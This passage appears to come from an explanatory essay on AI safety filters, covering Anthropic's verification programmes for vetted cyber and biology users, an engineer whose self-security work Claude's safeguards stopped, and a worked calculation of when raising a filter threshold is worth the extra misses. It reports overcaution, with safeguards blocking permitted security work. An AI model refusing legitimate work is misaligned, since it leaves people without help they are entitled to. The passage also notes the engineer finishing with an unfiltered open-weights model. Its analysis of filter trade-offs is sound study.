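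Anthropic runs two such programmes. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the Cyber Verification Program reduces safeguards for accepted teams working on systems they are authorised to protect. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Through these programmes, vetted organisations can use the Mythos models, which are the Fable models with fewer restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest Mythos model. Anthropic also uses less formal evidence, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way it tries to block fewer legitimate requests.

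Verification puts the burden of a false alarm on the person it affects. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes using Claude to find a security flaw in the engineer's own product before the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the verification programme's conditions, which included showing an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no certainty of approval, and finished the job with a model whose weights anyone can download.

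### When loosening is right

Suppose a higher threshold would reduce the filter's detection rate from 95 to 90 percent and its false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the filter would miss 10 harmful requests instead of 5 and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000. That is 800 fewer false alarms for each additional miss, so loosening the filter is right if a miss does less harm than 800 false alarms.

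Loosening a filter probably does more good than harm for requests that many unrestricted models would also answer. A miss then adds only the harm that the requester could not have done otherwise, which may be close to none, while false alarms can leave real security flaws unrepaired and drive people to models with no filter at all, as they did with the engineer. The opposite is true for help with a biological weapon, because a single miss could do more harm than any number of false alarms that block biologists. This is why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at first.

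The case for a filter can change over time. Anthropic justifies its strictest safeguards on the grounds that its models have abilities people can't get elsewhere. Once freely available models catch up in a field, the safeguards there mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

Loosening a filter is also easier to defend if something else catches the additional hazards it misses. Uber relied on its operators to do this during the one second in which the software suppressed braking. Its cameras recorded where the operators were looking, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked the recordings.
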